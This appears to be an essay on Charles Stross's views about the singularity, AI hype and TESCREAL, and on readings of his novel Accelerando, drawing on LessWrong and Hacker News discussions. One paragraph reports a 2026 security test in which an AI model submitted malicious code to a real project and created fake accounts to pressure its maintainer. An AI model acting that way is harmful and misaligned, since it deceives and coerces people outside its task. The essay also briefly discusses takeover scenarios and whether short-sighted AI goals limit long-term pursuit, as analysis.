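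In answers he emailed to a LessWrong user that summer, Stross said he was much more worried about cheap genetic engineering. He mentioned an Australian mousepox experiment in which, he thought, researchers had probably stumbled on a short, cheap path to human extinction. But he had conceded that he could not rule out a hard takeoff, so Hertling's later objection to Naam, about preparing for unlikely events, applies to him too. Stross's essay gives reasons not to plan one's life around a singularity, but it gives no reason why a few people shouldn't work on the risk.

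### Does singularity belief rebuild Christianity?

The second part of Stross's criticism, which he had taken up by 2008, concerns the believers. Soft Machines (2009), a blog, cites a post from the previous summer, *That old-time new-time religion*, for Stross's then-current views. Stross also liked the phrase "the rapture of the nerds", which he credited to the novelist Ken MacLeod. The rapture is the moment when some Christians believe God will lift believers up to heaven.

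About a week after the 2011 essay, Stross wrote a post, much of it quoted by Futurismic, about Nikolai Fyodorov, a 19th-century Russian Orthodox teacher and librarian. Fyodorov believed that evolution was leading humanity to perfection and that death was the main sign that it was still imperfect. He wanted people to achieve immortality and then raise the dead to share it. Because the Earth would become overcrowded, they would also have to colonise the oceans and space. Stross called Fyodorov a taproot of Extropian thought. In Accelerando, posthumans similarly reconstruct people from history and send them to Saturn.

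In 2012 Stross and Cory Doctorow used MacLeod's phrase as the title of a comic novel, *The Rapture of the Nerds*. Most of the minds in it have left Earth for a cloud of machinery around the sun and send back designs for disruptive inventions. Huw, a Welshman who hates technology, has to serve on a jury that decides which inventions to allow. Stross wrote in Newcomb's thread that the book was partly an argument with *Accelerando*, and that Christian apocalyptic ideas from the first century lay under "the extropian rug". When a reader asked whether these ideas began with Christianity, he answered that Jewish sects had held them earlier and that he would be startled if they had no older sources.

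By 2025 Stross was using a newer name, TESCREAL, for what he was criticizing. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres introduced the acronym in 2023 for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Stross told AFP that TESCREAL is what happens when bright, technically minded "former Christians" reinvent religion. He compared how they combine technological ideas to how Christianity absorbed beliefs from many places. On LessWrong, he called TESCREAL as a whole "a re-implementation of Christianity" and added that he had been raised Jewish and wanted none of it.

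LessWrong readers had already answered this kind of argument in 2011, calling it guilt by association in *[LINK] Charlie Stross*, a discussion of the Fyodorov post. One commenter parodied it by arguing that because Martin Luther was viciously antisemitic and the Enlightenment drew on the Reformation, anybody who claims the heritage of the Enlightenment is antisemitic. Another wrote that Fyodorov's religion would matter only if modern transhumanists shared some of his mistaken beliefs. A third complained that Stross never said whether he thought transhumanism was false, unscientific or just good material for fiction.

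The objection is correct about the forecasts. Whether software can improve itself quickly is a technical question, and a prediction can resemble a religious one and still come true. Warnings about nuclear war, for example, also describe a possible end of the world. The history could still give an outsider reason to trust believers' confidence less, if they believe in a singularity because it offers them comfort or immortality. But Stross would need evidence about why they believe it, and he offers none with his remark about former Christians.

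In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026), Torres instead concludes from the shared ancestry that people who fear AI will destroy humanity and people who want to build it faster are having a family dispute. That ancestry may explain why both groups take superintelligence seriously, but it does not show which of them is right.

*August 2026 AI links* (2026) describes a related view from the management scholar Otto Scharmer, who thinks the race to superintelligence repeats the biblical story of the Last Day. It also says he heard no talk of AI utopia or doom in his conversations during a week in China. His experience fits the idea that culture shapes how people talk about AI, but a week of conversations is thin evidence, and Chinese companies are still building advanced models.

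Stross is using the comparison in fiction again. He told AFP about a story in which humanity's distant descendants follow TESCREAL religions and fight holy wars over the rules of a heaven for uploaded minds that nobody has built. He has been working on the novel, *Ghost Engine*, since 2015. In January 2026, Stross (2026) was planning another rewrite and told readers not to expect the book before 2027.

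### Language models and the bubble

In the same LessWrong exchange, Stross said that present AI was "definitely not actual intelligence-in-a-box". He called it a hype bubble and was "pretty certain it's going to burst in the next few months". The comment dates from 4 October 2025 or earlier, since it appears in a copy of *Accelerando as a slow, reasonably nice takeoff story* stored that day.

In a blog post that December, Stross wrote that a language model uses the statistics of language to produce something with the structure of an answer, rather than answering the question. He speculated that chief executives are unusually easy to impress with a machine that generates plausible arguments, because they spend much of their time judging between competing ones. This would explain why they press AI on their staff. He cited a study in which programmers worked 19% slower with AI tools but believed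 they were 20% faster.

He held to this view in a later post quoted in *August 2026 AI links*. He wrote that language models are "word-association mechanisms" with no body and no way to connect their text to the world, and that people imagine a mind behind the words because they evolved to look for intentions everywhere.

Stross may well be right that AI systems are not conscious, and nothing they had done by December 2026 shows that they are. But his claim that they only imitate answers is wrong. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote about the proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Both come with versions for Lean, a program that checks each step and would have rejected something that merely looked like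 a proof.

The programming study is also a poor guide to newer systems. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

The 2011 essay has a more mixed record. Stross predicted "increasingly solicitous machines" with the intelligence of "the serving hand rather than the commanding brain". That describes the chatbots companies now sell well, since they are meant to be helpful and to understand loosely worded requests. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models, which THE Journal reported in September 2026, ranks human control above capability and requires a model to accept being shut down.

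But obliging machines proved less safe than Stross expected. He had written that people would risk disaster only if they had "self-destructive impulses". In a July 2026 security test, an Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The UK AI Security Institute ran the test and reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. The institute had switched off some safeguards, but nobody had set out to build a machine with a will of its own. The LessWrong commenters' argument about goals fits this case better than Stross's does.

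Stross also ruled out any takeoff, even a slow one. No hard takeoff had happened by December 2026, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July that "we are now, like, in the singularity". A slow takeoff is harder to dismiss now that AI helps to improve AI. The companies disagree about how much that help matters. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October, according to Decrypt, but in an interview published the next month its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

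Stross had told his LessWrong correspondent to watch for a good working simulation of a neuron, together with a model of how the brain operates, or for a household robot that could clean a toilet or hem a pair of jeans. AI has since progressed in language, programming and mathematics without either.

His forecast about the bubble was wrong on timing. "The next few months" had passed by the spring of 2026, and in June *AI doomerism is misplaced* (Farah, 2026) still reported Doctorow's ideas about how to pop the bubble. In November Anthropic raised about $81 billion in what the Associated Press called the biggest public offering ever. Fortune put the shares about 45% above the offer price on 4 December. Fortune also reported that the company had made an operating loss in the third quarter and promised about $895 billion in future spending, so a crash could still come.

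A reader on LessWrong asked Stross for a forecast that could be checked, such as the probability that Nvidia's share price would fall by a fifth within six months. Stross gave no such figure in the exchange. Raemon, who wrote the post, agreed with Stross that AI was in a bubble but did not think a crash would prove much about the technology. He wrote that the internet still came to dominate the market after the dotcom bubble burst.

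## Is Accelerando a warning that its admirers misread?

By 2023 Stross was blaming science fiction, including his own, for some of what technology billionaires believe. That November he gave a conference talk in Stuttgart titled "We're sorry we created the Torment Nexus". Werdmuller (2023) quotes his "heartfelt apology for my part in the silicon valley oligarchy's rise to power". *Science Fiction Is Not a Manual for the Future* (2023) reports that he cited a similar argument by Karl Schroeder, who thinks the ideas of 20th-century science fiction are leading society the wrong way. Another blog post, *…ever wonder why the 21st century feels like we're living in a…*, quotes Stross tracing the TESCREAL beliefs to an "uncritical reading" of bad old science fiction.

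The title refers to a joke that the game designer Alex Blechman posted on Twitter in 2021. In the joke, a science fiction author invents the Torment Nexus as a cautionary tale, and a technology company later proudly announces that it has built the Torment Nexus from the classic novel *Don't Create The Torment Nexus*.

### Warnings or bad advice?

Stross made the same case to a wider audience in Scientific American's *Tech Billionaires Need to Stop Trying to Make the Science Fiction They…*, writing that billionaires "have mistaken cautionary tales and entertainments for a road map". His examples were Elon Musk's plans for Mars, Jeff Bezos's orbital habitats, Peter Thiel's money for life extension and AI, and the $10 billion Mark Zuckerberg had spent on the Metaverse, a virtual world from Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash*.

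Most of the article, though, criticizes the fiction. Stross says that Hugo Gernsback founded the genre in 1926 on capitalist success, faith in gadgets and frontier colonialism, and that the racist editor John W. Campbell then shaped it for decades. Writers inherit these assumptions because they are entertainers who recycle what earlier audiences liked. He compares the genre to a language model whose training text is full of other language models' output.

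In Noahpinion's *In defense of science fiction*, the economist Noah Smith accepts that readers sometimes take a warning as an invitation. Michael Lewis wrote *Liar's Poker* to expose the excesses of bond trading, and fans wrote to ask him how to become bond traders. But Smith thinks Stross drifts from this argument into a very different one, that the old stories promote conquest and elitism. The two arguments also conflict, because if the stories do promote these ideas, a billionaire who comes away believing them has not misread the stories.

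Of Stross's examples, only the Metaverse clearly comes from a dystopia. Aeon's *Silicon Valley has a science fiction problem* (2026) opens with Musk telling Pentagon leaders that January, "We want to make Star Trek real". This more recent example doesn't fit the joke either, because few people would call *Star Trek* a cautionary tale.

In *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, the literary scholars Boucher and McAvan (2026) look for the books that technology leaders name. They report that commentators generally agree that the billionaires have misread dystopias as utopias. They quote Stross for this view, but find that the writers he lists suggest a general cultural atmosphere more than the specific books these leaders read. They identify Iain M. Banks as the favourite. His Culture novels describe a society without money or compulsory work, run by benevolent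 superintelligent machines. Musk named rockets after Banks's spaceships, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the series the best picture of life after human-level AI, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei cited it in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*.

Banks was a socialist who hated the super-rich, so some admirers surely misread him. Boucher and McAvan add that the novels are themselves ambivalent. The Culture's secret service, Special Circumstances, does evil to bring about good, and the Culture's machines govern without much politics. Anyone who wants to justify present disruption with future abundance can find material in the books without distorting them. Boucher and McAvan call such fiction an ideological "readymade" that people use to explain or defend their actions, but do not claim that it determines those actions.

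This account is more convincing than the joke, and it fits Stross too. On Hacker News in 2026 he wrote that he wants "Banksian fully automated luxury gay space communism". He evidently doesn't object to taking a future from a novel, as long as it is the right future and billionaires don't own it.

### The slow takeoff on LessWrong

Raemon's post is gloomier than its title, *Accelerando as a slow, reasonably nice takeoff story*, which suggests the kind of misreading that Stross complains about. He was addressing people who expect a slow takeoff but picture only its early years, when humans can still follow events. They imagine many competing powers, in a world where defensive technology and a balance of power keep something like a normal economy going. Raemon calls this a "d/acc" world, short for defensive acceleration. Nobody in it builds a friendly AI strong enough to impose permanent safeguards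 on everyone else.

Raemon thought such a world unlikely, but he wanted somebody to work out what it would be like decades later, and he decided that Stross more or less had. His post strings together the news bulletins that open the novel's chapters and describe the solar system decade by decade, and it leaves out most of the family's story. He thought it helped that Stross had not been trying to win a political argument, but he saw a drawback in Stross having to tell a story humans could understand.

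So "reasonably nice" was Raemon's upper limit. He found the novel unrealistically optimistic, and about as optimistic as a coherent story could be on assumptions he did not share. In a postscript he doubted that humans would survive as well as they seem to in the book. He pointed out that nobody knows whether the Vile Offspring are conscious, which affects whether their success is worth anything. He also thought the book lacked Robin Hanson's argument that once all the matter within reach is claimed, and nothing limits how fast minds can copy themselves, their numbers should grow until each has barely enough to live on.

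A commenter in the thread was closer to Stross's view. He recalled "near-messianic" believers in the singularity in the 2000s and thought many readers of *Accelerando* and similar books had decided to build the Torment Nexus. He suspected this was one reason Stross stopped writing such books. But he did not name any of these readers, and Raemon is not one of them.

### More hardware or a better program?

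In the thread's most useful discussion, one commenter compared what makes superintelligence possible in *Accelerando* and in Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*. In Stross's book, it depends on an abundance of hardware. Uploads and AIs exist for years before anything exceeds human understanding, and the decisive change comes when they take the inner planets apart for computing material and most of civilisation moves into the space this creates. Vinge's superintelligence comes from an algorithm instead. A human expedition exploring an ancient alien archive accidentally revives a malign AI called the Blight, which makes itself superintelligent and kills the explorers.

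According to the bulletins, the solar system has about 1,000 MIPS of computing power per gram of matter in the novel's fifth decade. Stross gives the planets a combined mass of 2×10^27 kilograms, so the total is about 2×10^33 MIPS. The narrator says this total cannot rise much further until somebody dismantles the larger planets. Later in the same chapter, after the work has begun, the shells around the sun hold 10^42 MIPS, roughly 500 million times as much.

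Another commenter objected that Vinge's AI, the Blight, needs hardware too. Vinge's galaxy has concentric zones, and more advanced technology works the farther out one goes. The Blight wakes in the Low Transcend, where almost the highest level of computing is possible, and it can reach into the inner zones only after it has run in the Low Transcend. The first commenter conceded that the other had a point.

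The contrast still holds, but less strongly. In Vinge's galaxy the computing capacity already exists, and a single program can quickly exploit it. In Stross's solar system people must first build the capacity, and everyone can see Mercury disappearing. Stross's kind of takeoff gives far more warning, although the inhabitants had no institution able to act on it. But hardware is not the whole cause in *Accelerando* either. According to a bulletin in the sixth chapter, humanity was displaced by an attack from self-aware corporations, which arose from the combination of business law and computing.

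### Why the post-humans stay at home

The human settlements in the last chapter survive because the minds around the sun do not pursue them. Raemon found this hard to believe, since a single expansionist mind would endanger every star system. Another commenter gave the novel's explanation. The market in Economics 2.0 changes so fast that leaving it even briefly is close to suicide for a trader. A probe to another star is a bad investment because the whole economy will have changed a billion times before it arrives.

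The same commenter did not accept the explanation. Even if every mind cares only about the very near future, one of them could buy a contract expecting to sell it a moment later to a buyer who expects to do the same, and so on down a chain to whoever finally owns the distant star system. Similarly, a person who plans to sell a house next year cares how much the buyer will expect it to be worth in twenty years. The commenter's lesson for AI safety was that making an AI short-sighted may not stop it from serving long-term ends.

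The argument is sound, but how much value reaches the present depends on the return each trader demands. Amber's starship takes about seven years, or 61,000 hours, to travel nearly three light years. If each holder keeps a contract for an hour and wants a 0.01% profit, the destination must be worth about 460 times the cost of the probe, which a whole star system easily could be. If each holder wants 0.1%, the destination must be worth more than 10^26 times the cost, and staying at home makes sense. Such high returns are plausible while the economy around the sun is growing explosively, but much less so once it has used up the planets, which is when distant stars should start to look attractive.

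The chain also needs somebody to honour the contracts. Stross makes that doubtful, since by the eighth chapter Economics 2.0 is becoming obsolete and humans use the name only for dealings they don't understand. Raemon still wondered why no group of pioneers would prefer an empty system of their own to the slums of a crowded one. He vaguely remembered that some older civilisations in the book had spread farther, and the last chapter does mention galaxy-sized intelligences a long way off. The novel's rule therefore has exceptions, and its humans are lucky not to live near one.

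### Does anyone survive?

Stross told Raemon in the thread that the book was "a lot less optimistic" than Raemon thought. Stross said that Aineko narrates it and is not benevolent. The survivors in the final chapter are simulations that Aineko runs for its own purposes. Most of humanity is dead by the eighth chapter, and the rest are refugees. On Hacker News in May 2026, posting as cstross, he told readers never to believe that the novel was techno-optimistic or pro-AI. He wrote that the human species is extinct by the end, "surviving only as simulations/memories recalled by something arguably not alive".

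The last chapter, *Survivor* (Stross, 2005), fully supports what he says about the cat. Aineko arrives wanting a fresh copy of Manfred to test a message from the far side of the router network. The message may be a trap, so Aineko plans to run the copy with it in a sealed environment, take out a one-word answer and destroy everything inside. In the argument that follows, Aineko admits that it conditioned Manfred's emotions and broke up his marriage because "A contented Manfred is an idle Manfred." It describes breeding the family as a hobby and tells them they make interesting pets.

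There are also signs that Aineko is the narrator. The chapter begins by counting the years between visits to the Macx family, and Aineko is the visitor. The narrator then wonders in the first person whom "we'll" find there.

The evidence that the survivors are simulations is weaker. Manfred walks through a place that the narrator calls the physical world "or a reasonable simulation thereof". He and Pamela ask whether their memories are real, and Aineko answers that they remember their experiences accurately, which does not mean the events happened. Pamela says she died in the flesh and Aineko remembered her, so she, at least, fits the description Stross gave on Hacker News. After Aineko leaves, Manfred is surprised that he is still there, then adds that this version of him only thinks he is.

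Other passages suggest the opposite. The narrator describes recognisable humans living across a hundred light years, in habitats with air, soil and children. Aineko's errand is also hard to explain if all this is happening inside Aineko. It refuses to use its own model of Manfred, which knows too much, and asks for one that has never been part of it. It complains that it cannot steal a copy from the local archive, though a simulator would not need its simulation's permission. The narrator may be lying, as Pamela warns, but then nothing in the chapter is reliable, including the evidence for Stross's reading. His interpretation of the ending is possible, but a reader who missed it was not careless.

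Most of humanity probably dies between the eighth and ninth chapters, later than he claims. In the seventh chapter, the population is about eleven billion "in various states of life and undeath". In the eighth, it is six billion, or sixty billion including duplicates and simulations of the dead, and most people with bodies still live on Earth. Even the lower figure is more than half of eleven billion. But only a few million people have reached Saturn, everyone with any sense is trying to leave Earth, and the Vile Offspring are about to dismantle the planet, which is gone by the ninth chapter.

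The case for reading Accelerando as a warning does not depend on human extinction. The guide given to refugees arriving at Saturn bans the formation of limited liability companies, with a cross-reference to the singularity, and advises against signing contracts with anything that runs Economics 2.0. Manfred thinks of the splendid habitats of the last chapter, where humans are safe and well fed but irrelevant, as a shanty town for minds that can never catch up.

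Some readers still find the book hopeful. In eamag's *Accelerando (2005)*, the Hacker News discussion where Stross commented, the user simpaticoder told him that the book was "definitely techno-optimistic" because whole classes of problems disappear once people are simulations. He wrote that people used such stories as an excuse to ignore climate change and disease, and argued that a dystopia would have shown the simulations to be imperfect or degraded. The novel does some of this, since the historical people sent to Saturn have invented memories with suspicious gaps. But simpaticoder is right about life in the last chapter, where a child who dies in a game comes back from a backup. Another user said that he had enjoyed the futurism when young and realized only on rereading the book 15 or 20 years later that the whole thing was a tragedy.

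Stross had also encouraged the first kind of reading. Glenn quotes an interview from the time of publication in which he took mature nanotechnology "as a given by the late 21st century" and saw no real practical obstacle to connecting brains directly to computers. A reader in 2005 could fairly conclude that he expected much of the technology in the novel to arrive. He could also have dreaded it, but the novel is much less blunt than his later statements about it.

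### Agents and lobsters

By 2026 many readers were treating the early chapters as a description of the present. The most prominent comparison in the Hacker News thread was with OpenClaw, a program that lets AI agents carry out tasks for their owner. The user SonnyTark wrote that Manfred has a future version of it in his glasses, and that his collapse when he loses them is what people now call skill atrophy. Another replied that nobody in a modern city could live without electricity and supermarkets either. A third said that OpenClaw mostly produced dead ends and lost work, and that comparing it to Manfred's agents was like calling hoverboards flying cars.

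SonnyTark also recalled automated companies that sue each other many times a second in front of AI courts. He was writing from memory, but another user quoted a passage that supports part of this, in which Manfred owns a web of companies that have other companies as their presidents, secretaries and shareholders, and regulations written in Python code. Several people doubted that judges would ever give up their authority to a machine. Others answered that companies can avoid judges by putting arbitration clauses in their contracts, and one linked to an AI arbitrator already on offer. SonnyTark had taken the book as a warning and called the whole resemblance scary. Another reader who had taken it that way adapted Blechman's joke to announce that a trillion dollars of investment had finally produced the Vile Offspring.

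OpenClaw's mascot is a lobster, and some users assumed it was a tribute to the uploaded lobsters in Stross's *Accelerando*. Others traced it to a pun on Claude, the name of Anthropic's AI model. One remembered that the project began as "ClawdBot", and another that it was called "OpenClaude" until Anthropic objected. A third said that his dictation software regularly turned "Claude Code" into "clawed code". The pun is enough to explain the lobster, so the mascot need not refer to *Accelerando*. One user suggested that both origins could be true, but nobody in the thread quoted OpenClaw's developers.
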